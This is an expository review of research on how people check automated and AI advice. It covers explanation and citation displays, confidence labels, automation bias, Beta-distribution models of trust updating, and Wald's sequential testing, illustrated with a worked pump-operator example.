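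Fok and Weld tabulated 29 comparisons from earlier studies and looked for complementary performance, in which a person and an AI system together do better than either alone. They found it in all five comparisons where the explanation allowed verification. They found it in only three of the other 24, and in those three comparisons, people saw only the recommendation and a confidence score. The difference is large, but it rests on just five comparisons with verifiable explanations, and Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were published. Most of the 29 comparisons also involved predictions from a fixed set of features, rather than the long written answers that people now get from AI assistants.

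*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) makes the argument measurable with a score for how well a justification helps people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. It reports that raising the score required adding suitable outside information. One would expect this from the shared sensor, since an AI system that rewords its own reasoning gives the reader nothing new to test it against.

### More checking, better detection and better decisions

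Experiments on explanations may measure whether people check more, detect more of the machine's errors, or make better final decisions. Success on one of these outcomes does not guarantee success on the others. An operator who looks at the shared-sensor gauge ten times checks more but detects no errors. An operator who rejects every warning catches every false one, but at p = 0.8 she would lose less by accepting them all.

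In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) found that people made better decisions without getting better at detecting errors. In the study, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, based on travel time, fuel use, how easily others could discover the vehicle, and conditions such as rain along the route. An automated aid recommended a vehicle and was right 75% of the time. For half the missions, its display showed only the weight it gave each consideration. For the other half, the display also showed which conditions the aid had taken into account and how much it had added or subtracted for each.

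The fuller display gave an explanation that people could check against the map. If the aid had missed a condition, that condition's symbol appeared on the map but not in the display. Participants accepted 91% of correct recommendations with this display, compared with about 86% without it, and decided about a second faster. However, there was no real difference in how often they rejected wrong recommendations (73% with the display and 72% without it).

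These rates imply that participants made the right choice about 86.5% of the time with the fuller display and 82.5% without it. They had averaged about 83% on 20 practice missions without the aid, so only with the fuller display did participants and the aid together clearly outperform either alone. This supports Fok and Weld on final decisions, although participants' unaided performance might have improved with more practice. But the gain came from rejecting fewer right recommendations, so such a display would not help a plant catch more false warnings, even if it saved money overall.

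In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) had already found something similar with 193 participants and an aid that was reliable on either 65% or 90% of missions. Participants correctly accepted 94% of right recommendations with a detailed display and 88% with a less detailed one. For an acceptance to count as correct, they also had to say whether the information behind the recommendation was accurate. With the detailed display, they rejected 76% of wrong recommendations from the less reliable aid and 65% from the more reliable one.

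Gegoff and colleagues suggest that participants looked less closely at the display when the aid was usually right, which could be a sensible way to save effort. But the study didn't record where participants looked, so some may have examined the details and failed to understand them. In either case, participants missed about a third of the reliable aid's errors even though the information needed to expose them was on the screen.

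### Confidence and uncertainty cues

An automated aid can also display a confidence rating. About half of Tatasciore and colleagues' participants saw labels rating the aid as "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and the researchers told them these meant 90% and 60%. The labels were accurate, as the aid was right on 45 of every 50 missions with the higher label and 30 of every 50 with the lower one. Yet these participants did no better overall than those who saw no labels.

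When the aid was only somewhat confident, participants rejected 74% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 64% when it was highly confident. But they also accepted fewer of its right ones, 87% compared with 91%. The aid's confidence affected how willing they were to follow it, but they didn't get better at telling its right recommendations from its wrong ones.

An accurate confidence label changes a person's starting probability but doesn't identify the mistake. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she should accept an unchecked recommendation at either 60% or 90%, so the label only helps her decide when to look more closely. The label could be more useful at the pump, where the operator's threshold for accepting a warning is about 71%. A 60% label would make her reject a warning she would otherwise have accepted, even if she couldn't reach the gauge.

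A long answer from an LLM may contain many claims, some much less certain than others. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether it helps to show where the uncertainty lies. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with an LLM's answer, and made half of the answers wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of its reasoning, or shading on individual words. Everyone could open links in the answer or search the web.

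The scores for reasoning steps led people to check less. Participants who saw them clicked links on about 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without uncertainty information, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. The shading on individual words didn't reduce checking significantly, but it raised agreement with the LLM from 67% to 73%. None of the displays changed accuracy significantly, and it stayed between 62% and 66%. Half of the answers were wrong, so the agreement and accuracy figures imply that people who saw the shading accepted about 58% of the wrong answers, compared with 52% in the group without it.

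Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the reasoning display was clear enough for people to judge the answer without looking elsewhere. Skipping those searches would be reasonable if the scores were a good guide to errors, but they came from the LLM that wrote the answers, and such models often remain overconfident when they are wrong. Participants relied on the model's assessment of itself instead of searches that could have exposed a false claim. Still, the experiment can't show that the level of detail was responsible, because the displays differed in how they estimated uncertainty as well as in design.

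### Sources and evidence beside the answer

Citations give readers a source outside the system to check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large controlled experiment in which explanations made people rely more on an LLM's answers, whether correct or incorrect. Over-reliance was lower when answers included citations or when the explanations of wrong answers were visibly inconsistent. It isn't clear that citations work by prompting people to check. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier question-answering study in which citations had a similar benefit, although participants opened any of the sources only 22% to 28% of the time. Merely seeing the name of a reputable source may have influenced them.

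Warren and colleagues removed both obstacles to studying this by putting the evidence on the same screen as the AI system's verdict and leaving out the names of the sources of that evidence. Each of 208 participants assessed eight factual claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, they saw the system's verdict, how certain it was, and two pieces of evidence that they could open with a click. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty.

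In trial runs, the researchers asked people whether each claim was true. People read the evidence and ignored the AI system, so the researchers changed the question to whether to use the system's verdict or do more research. Even then, 64% of participants opened both pieces of evidence for every claim, and only three never opened any. The share who opened both every time was 83% among those given no written explanation and 55% to 57% among those given one.

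Participants used the verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. The type of explanation made no significant difference to either figure. People with explanations read less evidence but didn't accept noticeably more wrong verdicts. Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence helps people judge an AI system's output. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, because every participant had access to the evidence.

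The AI system had based its verdict on the same evidence. A reader could discover that the system had misread a document, just as the pump operator could discover a misread sensor log, but if the document itself was false, the reader had nothing to compare it with. Some participants looked for signs of quality in the text and gave more credit to evidence with statistics, even though they did not know where the numbers came from.

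In medical imaging, the doctor can often re-examine the evidence. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, asked 56 people with clinical training whether each of 24 chest radiographs showed fluid around the lungs. An AI recommendation was right for 18 images and wrong for six. Half of the participants could open a card listing which region to inspect and what to look for, such as a blunted angle at the base of the lung. The card contained no further opinion about the diagnosis.

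Eye-tracking glasses recorded where participants looked. When the recommendation was wrong, those who could open the card switched their gaze between the recommendation and the radiograph 8.5 times on average, compared with 6.0 times for the others. They also looked at the radiograph for 5.1 seconds, compared with 4.3, but they took longer overall, and the share of their time spent on it didn't change.

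There is only weak evidence that the extra glances led to better detection. Participants with the card rejected 56.5% of the wrong recommendations, and those without it rejected 51.2%. With 28 people in each group and six wrong recommendations per person, the difference is about nine of the 168 decisions in each group. Han and colleagues don't claim that this difference shows better diagnosis, and they note that the extra glances may reflect uncertainty or a more demanding display. The study counted an answer as wrong if it disagreed with the label in a public image collection, and it had no independent clinical diagnosis to confirm those labels.

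### An AI explanation as the check

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, directly compared original evidence with an AI system's account of it, which none of the experiments above did. Their 162 participants checked answers that an AI system had extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. Each person judged 15 answers, of which 30% on average were wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that a search program rated most relevant, and the last saw an LLM's explanation of the answer.

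| Material for checking | Seconds per correct judgment | Judged correctly | Answers accepted | Wrong answers detected (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% |
| LLM explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 40% |

The last column follows from the two before it, given that 30% of answers were wrong. Irons and colleagues report that people were significantly worse at detecting wrong answers with the explanation than with either alternative. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, because people who read the explanation accepted nearly all the right answers. A researcher who looked only at the percentage of correct judgments could easily have concluded that the explanation saved 20 seconds and did little harm.

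The importance of this difference depends on the losses. If the loss were 100 for accepting a wrong answer and 40 for rejecting a right one, as in the pump example, the average loss per answer would be about 10 with the full article or the three paragraphs, about 18 with the explanation, and 30 if every answer were accepted. The paragraphs would be the best of the three checks, because they take less time than the article and lead to about the same loss.

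Irons and colleagues excluded articles for which a participant hadn't opened the supporting material or, in the two groups with shorter material, had opened it for fewer than four of the five answers. The difference between the groups therefore wasn't caused by some people refusing to look. Participants who read the explanations did check, in that they gathered more material before deciding, but that material was poor at exposing errors.

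The researchers told participants that "a different AI" would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. In fact, the same model produced both the answers and the explanations, and the researchers had instructed it to justify each answer, right or wrong. Sometimes it explained why a wrong answer was wrong, but participants still missed most of the errors. This is similar to the gauge on the shared sensor, with the added problem that the person relying on the check believes it is independent. A different model, asked for the case for and against an answer, might do much better, so this result doesn't show that a second AI system is useless as a check.

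Participants who saw the explanations also put more trust in the system that had extracted the answers, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 and 4.3 in the other groups. Yet participants rated the explanations themselves as no more trustworthy than the article or the paragraphs. Irons and colleagues suggest that people who accepted more answers inferred that the system was more accurate. If so, an uninformative check does further harm by making the operator more willing to accept the next recommendation. The participants were members of the public with little at stake, and professional data curators might be harder to convince.

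### When the check itself is difficult

People can fail to use even an informative check if it demands too much of them. Human factors researchers had tended to associate automation bias with people who monitor a machine while doing other tasks. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), a systematic review of research in healthcare and other fields, also found it in people doing a single task. These tasks typically involved diagnosis, and checking the machine's advice was complex. The review concluded that the bias seems to depend on how much mental effort a decision demands, whether or not the person has other work to do.

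People have more reason to skip a demanding check, and those who attempt it may still miss the error. Irons and colleagues' results are consistent with this. The three groups were about equally accurate on short answers, such as the location of a study. For lists and summaries, people had to compare the answer with several parts of the article. On these, the group that saw the LLM's explanation accepted many more answers than the other two groups and was less accurate than the group with the full article.

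The review provides limited evidence because few of the studies it covers reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control group. A later experiment, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, also found no effect of task complexity. Participants missed prescribing errors when the software gave no alert and followed some alerts that were wrong. They made these mistakes about equally often whether the task was simple or complex, and whether or not the researchers interrupted them. This doesn't quite contradict the review, which concerns how hard it is to check a recommendation, because a complex task can have an easy check. For example, a path through a large maze is easy to check once someone has drawn it.

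Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, found that fewer participants opened the relevant drug references when the software's advice was wrong than when they had no software. Those who spent a smaller share of their time viewing the references made more errors. The references were independent of the alerts and could expose a wrong one, so less checking probably let more errors through.

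Lyell and Coiera suggest reducing automation bias by lowering the decision-maker's mental load. This is sensible as long as the easier check can still expose an error. In Irons and colleagues' study, participants rated their workload at 9.7 out of 20 with the three paragraphs and 9.5 with the LLM's explanation, compared with 11.6 for the full article. The two shorter forms reduced workload by similar amounts, but participants caught twice as many errors with the paragraphs as with the explanation.

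## Updating trust after each result

When the gauge contradicts a warning, the pump operator should lower her estimate of the probability that the warning is right from 0.80 to about 0.33. She should also lower her trust in the monitoring system, which she carries over to the next warning, but by much less, because one doubtful warning is weak evidence about the others. The more experience her trust is based on, the less it should fall.

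### Trust as a Beta distribution

The operator's figure of 0.80 comes from the system's record. If that record is only ten warnings, eight right and two wrong, the system's true reliability could easily be 0.7 or 0.9. A Beta distribution represents this uncertainty as a curve over every possible reliability from 0 to 1, and the curve is higher where a value is more plausible. Its shape depends on α, here the number of right warnings, and β, the number of wrong ones. Its height at reliability r is proportional to r^(α−1) × (1 − r)^(β−1), and the distribution's mean is α/(α + β).

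With α = 8 and β = 2, the mean is 0.80, and there is a 90% chance that the reliability lies between about 0.57 and 0.96. A record of 80 right and 20 wrong has the same mean but narrows the range to between about 0.73 and 0.86. (Statisticians often start both counts at one, so that someone with no record treats all reliabilities as equally plausible. The example leaves this out.)

The operator adds 1 to α when a warning proves right and 1 to β when it proves wrong. One verified error therefore lowers her trust from 8/10 to 8/11, or about 0.73. If she had started from 80 right and 20 wrong warnings, the same error would have lowered it only to 0.79.

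This rule assumes that she finds out for certain whether the warning was right. If a gauge reading contradicts the warning, there is still a one-in-three chance that the warning was right, so her trust should fall only to about 0.76.

| What the operator learns | Probability that this warning is right | Trust carried to the next warning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The gauge supports the warning | 0.95 | 0.81 |
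| The gauge contradicts the warning | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| A gauge on the same sensor agrees | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A crew opens the pump and finds a fault | 1 | 0.82 |
| A crew opens the pump and finds nothing wrong | 0 | 0.73 |

### Seven successes and the end of checking

Suppose a maintenance crew follows up every warning the operator checks and reports whether it was correct, but nobody follows up the warnings she accepts unchecked. If the next seven warnings are all correct, α rises to 15 and her trust to 15/17, or 0.882. With the losses in the pump example, a check costing 6 stops being worthwhile once trust reaches about 0.881, so she stops checking and shuts the pump down at every warning. After six correct warnings, her trust would have been 0.875 and she would still have checked. An error would have kept her checking for much longer, because reaching the limit takes 7.4 correct warnings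 for every wrong one. With three errors on record instead of two, she would have needed fifteen correct warnings instead of seven.

She hasn't been careless, but now that she has stopped checking, she gets no new evidence about whether the warnings are right. Suppose a sensor starts to drift and only 60% of warnings are right. She expects to lose about 12 per warning but actually loses 40. If she had followed the gauge, she would have lost 16.4, including the check. One verified error would lower her trust to 0.83 and make her start checking again, but she never sees one, so her trust stays at 0.88.

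A run of correct warnings can lead an operator to stop checking too early, even if the system's reliability never changes. A system that is right 80% of the time has about a 21% chance of getting seven warnings in a row right. An operator who stops checking at that point loses 20 per warning from then on, instead of 13.2.

Part of the problem is that her calculation counts only what a check saves on the current warning. At 0.882, checking costs her 0.12 more than accepting, but it has a 12% chance of finding an error, after which checking the next warning would save her 4. One more check is therefore worthwhile even if she expects only one more warning. Computer scientists call this a trade-off between exploration and exploitation. If she considers future warnings, she will keep checking for longer, but she may still stop eventually because each success makes the next check look more wasteful.

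### How far failures and successes move trust

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) measured how people's trust in an automated aid changes from one result to the next. Seventy-five people took a memory test with the aid's help. They first saw 150 pictures for two seconds each. In each of 40 trials, they then chose which of two similar pictures they had seen before, received the aid's advice, made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid on a scale that the researchers converted to 0–100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

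| Participant's first answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

When Yang and colleagues compared cases that differed only in whether the advice was right, the average fall in trust after wrong advice was 2.6 to 3.1 times the average rise after right advice. Earlier experiments had found the same asymmetry, but their participants saw only one or two failures. In this experiment, the least reliable aid failed 12 times in 40 trials.

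Even an ideal learner would show this asymmetry, which researchers often describe as a negativity bias. In the Beta update, an error moves the mean α/β times as far as a success. For the operator with eight right warnings and two wrong ones, an error lowers her trust by 0.073 and a success raises it by 0.018, a ratio of four. A success moves her trust less because she already expects the warnings to be right. The ideal ratio would be about 2.3 for an aid with 70% reliability, 4 for 80% and 9 for 90%, so a ratio of about 3 doesn't show that participants overreacted to failures.

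The ideal ratio rises steeply with reliability, but Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of reliability on the size of changes in trust. With 75 people divided among three reliability levels, they could have missed a moderate effect. Trust still ended up higher for more reliable aids, at 57 points for the least reliable, 74 for the middle one and 82 for the most reliable, because people saw more failures from the less reliable aids.

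Participants also lost less trust after wrong advice if they had ignored it and answered correctly. Their trust fell by 3.7 points in those cases, compared with 5.0 when they had followed the advice and answered wrongly. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias. The advice was equally wrong in both cases, so it was equally strong evidence about the aid. A pump operator with the same bias would lose less trust after ignoring a false warning than after stopping production because of one, and might keep trusting a poor system because its errors had not yet hurt her.

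Correct advice raised trust more when the participant's own first answer had been wrong. Yang and colleagues also treat this as a bias, but it could be sensible. Pictures that a person gets wrong are probably harder, and an aid shows more ability by succeeding on hard cases than on easy ones.

Better evidence that people overweight failures comes from a model that already accounts for the asymmetry expected from ideal updating. In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, Guo and Yang (2020) represent trust as a Beta distribution, but they add wˢ to α after each success and wᶠ to β after each failure, with weights that differ by person. They fitted the model to data from 39 people who worked with four simulated surveillance drones for 100 trials and rated their trust after each trial. Its predictions had a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. For most participants,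 wᶠ was larger than wˢ, so failures affected their trust more than equal weighting would imply.

In Guo and Yang's model, a person's trust in a machine with constant reliability r settles at r·wˢ/(r·wˢ + (1 − r)·wᶠ). This equals r if she weights successes and failures equally, but unequal weights lead to a permanent error. With Guo and Yang's example weights of 20 for a success and 50 for a failure, her trust in an 80% reliable machine would settle at only about 0.62, however long she used it. At the pump, she would keep checking until about 95% of warnings were right. That would waste effort on a good system, but it would also protect her from stopping too soon. Guo and Yang sort people into Bayesian decision makers, oscillators and disbelievers, so no single pair of weights is likely to describe everyone.

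### How recent errors weigh

A plain count gives old and recent errors the same weight, which makes sense only if the machine's ability stays constant. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) lists this assumption among the limitations of Guo and Yang's model. Other models in the review give recent events more weight. Lee and Moray's 1992 model predicts trust from its level on the previous trial and from the machine's performance and faults on the previous and current trials. A 2017 model by Akash and colleagues includes a running average of past trust that gives older levels less weight.

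The pump operator could let old results fade by multiplying both counts by 0.9 before adding each new one. Over time, the counts would total about ten, however many warnings she had seen, and one error would lower her trust from 0.88 to about 0.79. She would notice a drifting sensor sooner but would also overreact more often to an isolated mistake. If she has stopped checking, fading can't make up for the missing evidence, because multiplying both counts by the same factor leaves her trust at 0.88 and only makes any later result count for more.

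It is less clear how the timing of errors affects trust, and the evidence doesn't support a simple rule that the latest error matters most. *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of drivers' trust in automation, cites one experiment in which late failures harmed trust more than early ones and another in which the opposite happened. The experiments measured trust differently, which may explain the conflict. In the first, participants filled in a questionnaire after the interaction, when a late failure would have been fresher in their memory. *Learning From the Slips of Others* describes a "first failure effect", in which the first error people see strongly influences how they deal with the machine afterwards. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, concludes that there is little research on timing and that the effect depends on the stakes, the severity of the error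 and what users expected. It also suggests that people who see many errors may stop noticing them.

### Gao and Lee's feedback loop

An operator's trust affects what she does, and what she does affects the evidence she sees next. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, put this loop into equations. Their operator repeatedly chooses between automatic and manual control of a plant. She has a belief about how capable the automation is, and her trust follows that belief with a delay:

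trust now = (1 − s) × previous trust + s × current belief + random variation

The parameter s sets how quickly her trust adjusts to her belief. Suppose s is 0.5 and her belief drops from 0.9 to 0.5 and stays there. Ignoring random variation, her trust goes from 0.9 to 0.7, then 0.6, then 0.55. Gao and Lee call this delay "inertia." The influence of any one moment's belief halves with each step, so recent experience counts most without completely replacing what came before.

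Her self-confidence in manual control changes in the same way. She switches to manual control when her self-confidence exceeds her trust by a certain margin, and switches back when her trust exceeds her self-confidence by the same margin. Each choice determines what she experiences next, which changes her beliefs and so affects her next choice.

Gao and Lee compared the model with data from 24 people who had run a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant. Faults appeared in either the automatic or the manual controls and worsened over ten trials. Some participants heard sounds linked to the state of the plant, while others heard unrelated noise. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in how much people used the automation under the four conditions. The margin for switching reproduced people's tendency to use one form of control for a whole trial.

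The model fits the data well, but Gao and Lee chose some of its settings to fit the same data. The data also provide little evidence about inertia. In one condition, the model accounted for 79% of the variance with s at 0.5 and 77% with s at 1, the value at which trust has no inertia. Participants' trust ratings are better evidence that trust changes with a delay.

Gao and Lee also used the model to simulate operators who can see how well the automation performs only while they are using it. These operators switch to manual control after a fault and are slow to return because they don't see that the fault is gone. Operators who can see the automation's performance all the time return sooner. Gao and Lee suggest this difference may explain why trust recovered quickly in some experiments but not in others. They didn't test this on their participants, whose trials always began under automatic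 control, which let them see how it was working.

In both this simulation and the pump example, the operator's choice cuts off the evidence that would correct her trust. She misses an improvement in the simulation because she trusts too little, and a decline at the pump because she trusts too much. Gao and Lee assume that without new evidence, an operator's belief gradually returns to its initial value. If the pump operator's trust drifted back from 0.88 to 0.80, she would start checking again without having learned anything new. Under a plain Beta count, her trust would stay at 0.88.

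### Hidden states of trust

Asking people to rate their trust after every result interrupts them. Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, instead inferred trust from people's decisions with a hidden Markov model. In such a model, a person is always in one of a few hidden states, each of which makes certain behaviour more or less likely. The next state depends on the present one rather than on the person's whole history. Li and colleagues used three states, labelled low, medium and high trust according to how often people in them accepted the AI's advice. The chance of moving between states also depended on the last result and on the task.

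They fitted the model to 245 online workers who each judged whether 20 people earned more than $50,000 a year. An AI system advised them and was right about 15 of the 20 people. After each decision, the workers learned whether it was correct. They gained 10 points for a correct decision, and for a wrong one some lost 5 points and others lost 20.

Workers with high trust were about 15 percentage points more likely to keep that trust after accepting correct advice than after accepting wrong advice. Correct advice mostly prevented trust from falling and did little to raise it. It made workers slightly more likely to move to a higher state of trust, but only when they had rejected the advice. This resembles what Yang and colleagues found, since correct advice seems to impress people more when they would have been wrong on their own.

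Workers with low trust were 19 percentage points more likely to remain in that state after accepting correct advice than after accepting wrong advice, which is hard to explain as learning. This result may come from how the model divides people into states, and it is a reason to be cautious about treating the inferred states as what people actually felt.

The hidden-state model predicted individual decisions better than several alternatives, including one in which people estimate the AI's accuracy from its past results, with older results counting for less, and then weigh the expected gains and losses. This suggests that people don't simply make that calculation. However, the hidden-state model could also use workers' backgrounds and task details, while the calculating model had only the AI's record and the stakes. The extra information may explain some of the hidden-state model's advantage.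 Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their model may not apply where people don't get immediate feedback, as can happen at the pump.

### Learning from unchecked answers

People learn something from advice they accept without checking, because some errors become obvious later. In Zerhoudi's simulation of readers who judge search results, each reader keeps a separate Beta distribution for every combination of subject and source, such as medical answers written by AI. A result she verifies changes the distribution's counts with a weight of 1, while one she accepts unchecked has a weight of 0.3 because she would catch only obvious errors. If she discards a result without checking it, the counts stay the same.

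With these weights, the pump operator's trust would rise from 0.80 to 0.818 after a verified success, but only to 0.806 after she accepted an unchecked warning that seemed right. She would stop checking after seven verified successes or 23 unchecked ones.

The lower weight slows the growth of unjustified trust but doesn't stop it. If the operator accepts every warning and never notices an error, each acceptance adds 0.3 to α and nothing to β, so her trust moves towards 1 even if many of the warnings are false. Zerhoudi multiplies the weight of 0.3 by an assumed error rate of 0.08 and concludes that the bias from unchecked results is at most about 0.024. That limit can't hold for an operator who verifies nothing, because if every new result has the same weight, the weight cancels out in the long run and her trust approaches the share of results that looked right to her.

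Zerhoudi's results give reason to doubt the weights. The average gap between trust and true accuracy was 0.162 for readers who sometimes verified, but only 0.121 for readers who accepted everything. Verified results count in full, so the readers who verified should have had the smaller gap. They may have done worse because the simulated checks misjudge accuracy 20% of the time but still get full weight. Readers who accept everything also never discard an observation. In real use, people who don't check may miss many more errors than these simulated readers do, which would leave their trust further from true accuracy.

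### Whether checking shows distrust

Much of the research on trust in automation assumes that people check less as they trust more, which is why Kohn and colleagues treat verification as a sign of distrust. Designers who accept this assumption expect that if people trust a good system as much as it deserves, they will need to check it less.

Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, argues that people who use chatbots every day check the answers routinely, and that they can trust a system and still check it. He surveyed 153 people, mostly computing and engineering students, and asked how far they agreed with statements such as "I generally trust the chatbot's answers" and "Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it". Two-thirds agreed that they double-checked. The correlation between trust and checking was 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17). One participant said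 they usually trusted the chatbot's responses when it had all the necessary data, but always checked them.

The survey is evidence against a strong inverse relationship but doesn't rule out a modest one. When Pyae removed five people who gave the same answer to every question, the correlation changed to −0.12, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.04. He measured each attitude with a single question, which tends to make correlations look weaker than they are. Like Ryser and colleagues, he relied on people's own accounts of how often they check.

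The correlation between trust and checking could be near zero even if everyone followed the pump calculation. In that calculation, checking is worthwhile only at middling levels of trust, so it rises and then falls as trust increases. A straight-line correlation can miss this pattern, and Pyae acknowledges that his analysis can't rule it out. People also differ in what they use a chatbot for and in how much a mistake would harm them. In his survey, 68% said they always verified factual content, but only 37% said the same of creative ideas. A general question about trust can't measure these differences.

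The evidence for the inverse account is indirect too. Yang and colleagues measured trust but not checking. Li and colleagues recorded whether people accepted advice, and Gao and Lee modelled whether they used automatic control. People can accept advice more often because they have stopped checking it, or because their checks keep supporting it. Gegoff and colleagues found that people missed more errors when an aid was usually right, which fits the inverse account but doesn't show that they checked less.

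The two accounts can both be right, because they concern different comparisons. An operator may check less as her own trust grows, even though differences in trust between operators reveal little about who checks more. Pyae surveyed each person only once, so he couldn't see whether anyone's checking declined as their trust grew. But he argues convincingly that a check alone doesn't show that someone distrusts a machine. The standard account remains plausible for an operator whose stakes and costs stay the same and whose trust is already fairly high.

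An operator who checks out of habit can notice when a sensor starts to drift, because she keeps getting evidence after a calculating operator has stopped checking. How much she loses by checking depends on how good the system is. When her trust is 0.88, she loses almost nothing by making a routine check instead of accepting the warning. When it is 0.95, she loses 5.8 per check.

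## Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

An operator with one gauge reads it and decides. If the plant has several gauges, each with its own sensor, she must also decide after every reading whether to take another. The standard statistical method is to keep a running total of the evidence and stop when it is high enough or low enough.

### Wald's sequential test

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced this method for choosing between two hypotheses, such as "this warning is right" and "this warning is wrong". The investigator looks at the total after each observation instead of fixing the number of observations in advance.

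The likelihood ratios of independent readings multiply, so the operator can add their natural logarithms instead. At the pump, each supporting reading has a ratio of 4.5 in favour of the warning and adds 1.50 to her total. Each contradicting reading has a ratio of 8 against the warning and subtracts 2.08. She accepts the warning if the total reaches an upper bound, rejects it if the total reaches a lower bound, and takes another reading while the total is between them.

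The bounds depend on how often she is willing to be wrong. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, lets the investigator decide which risks to accept. If she is willing to accept a share *a* of wrong warnings and reject a share *b* of right ones, the upper bound is roughly ln((1 − *b*)/*a*) and the lower bound roughly ln(*b*/(1 − *a*)). With *a* at 5% and *b* at 10%, the bounds are 2.89 and −2.25.

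| Readings so far | Total | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| One supporting | 1.50 | Checks again |
| Two supporting | 3.01 | Accepts |
| One contradicting | −2.08 | Checks again |
| Two contradicting | −4.16 | Rejects |
| One of each | −0.58 | Checks again |
| Two supporting, one contradicting | 0.93 | Checks again |

The last row applies when the contradicting reading comes first or second, because two supporting readings at the start would have ended the test.

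With these bounds, she takes about two and a half readings on average, whether the warning is right or wrong. If she had to fix the number in advance, she would need four readings to keep both errors within the same limits. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average under either hypothesis. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) sets out this result.

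The formulas for the bounds are approximate because the total usually jumps past a bound instead of landing on it. Two supporting readings take it to 3.01, when 2.89 would have been enough. The approximation assumes that any single result is small compared with the bounds (*Wald-Kernel*, 2015). This assumption fits the pump poorly because one contradicting reading covers most of the distance to the lower bound. The operator would accept about 4% of wrong warnings and reject about 3% of right ones, so she would be checking somewhat more than her limits require.

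### What a second check is worth

Wald's total starts at zero, so it leaves out what the operator believed before the first reading. Losses count only if she considers them when choosing the error rates. Busemeyer and Rapoport (1988), in *Psychological Models of Deferred Decision Making*, describe an optimal rule that includes both prior beliefs and losses. Its total starts at the logarithm of the prior odds, and its bounds depend on the losses from each mistake and from further observations.

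The operator's prior odds are 4 to 1, so her total starts at 1.39. She should accept the warning rather than reject it when the total is above 0.92, which corresponds to the threshold probability of 0.714.

| Readings so far | Total | Probability that the warning is right | Loss from deciding now | Value of one more check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 0.800 | 20 | 12.8 |
| One supporting | 2.89 | 0.947 | 5.3 | 0.42 |
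| One contradicting | −0.69 | 0.333 | 13.3 | 0 |
| One of each | 0.81 | 0.692 | 27.7 | 18.8 |

After one supporting reading, a second check could still change her decision. A contradicting result would lower the probability to 0.692, and she would reject the warning and leave the pump running. But that result has only a 14% chance of occurring, and the two choices would then be almost equally bad, with rejecting the warning saving her about 3.1. The second check is therefore worth only 0.42, and she should accept the warning without it unless it costs less than that.

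After one reading of each kind, deciding at once would carry a higher average loss than deciding before she had read any gauge. The two readings have left her close to the threshold, where another reading is most valuable, and a person who had planned to decide after two would stop without it.

### Looking more than one check ahead

After one contradicting reading, the probability is 0.333, and rejecting the warning loses 13.3 on average. One more reading can't change that decision, because a contradicting reading lowers the probability to 0.059 and a supporting one raises it only to 0.692, still below the threshold. An operator who takes another reading only if its expected benefit exceeds the loss from taking it will therefore stop, however small that loss is.

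Two more readings could change her mind, since the probability that the warning is right would rise to 0.910 if both supported it. Suppose she takes one more reading, rejects the warning if that reading contradicts it, and takes a second reading if the first supports it. Out of 300 warnings that one gauge has already contradicted, 100 are right and 200 are wrong. The first new reading supports 90 of the right warnings and 40 of the wrong ones, so she takes a second in 130 cases. The second reading supports 81 right warnings and 8 wrong ones.

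She accepts those 89 warnings, 8 of which are wrong, for a loss of 800. She rejects the rest, 19 of which are right, for a loss of 760. Her average loss per warning is 5.2, compared with 13.33 if she had rejected all 300, so the plan saves her 8.13 per warning. It uses an average of 1.43 readings per warning, which at 3 per reading reduces that gain by 4.3, leaving her 3.8 better off than if she had stopped.

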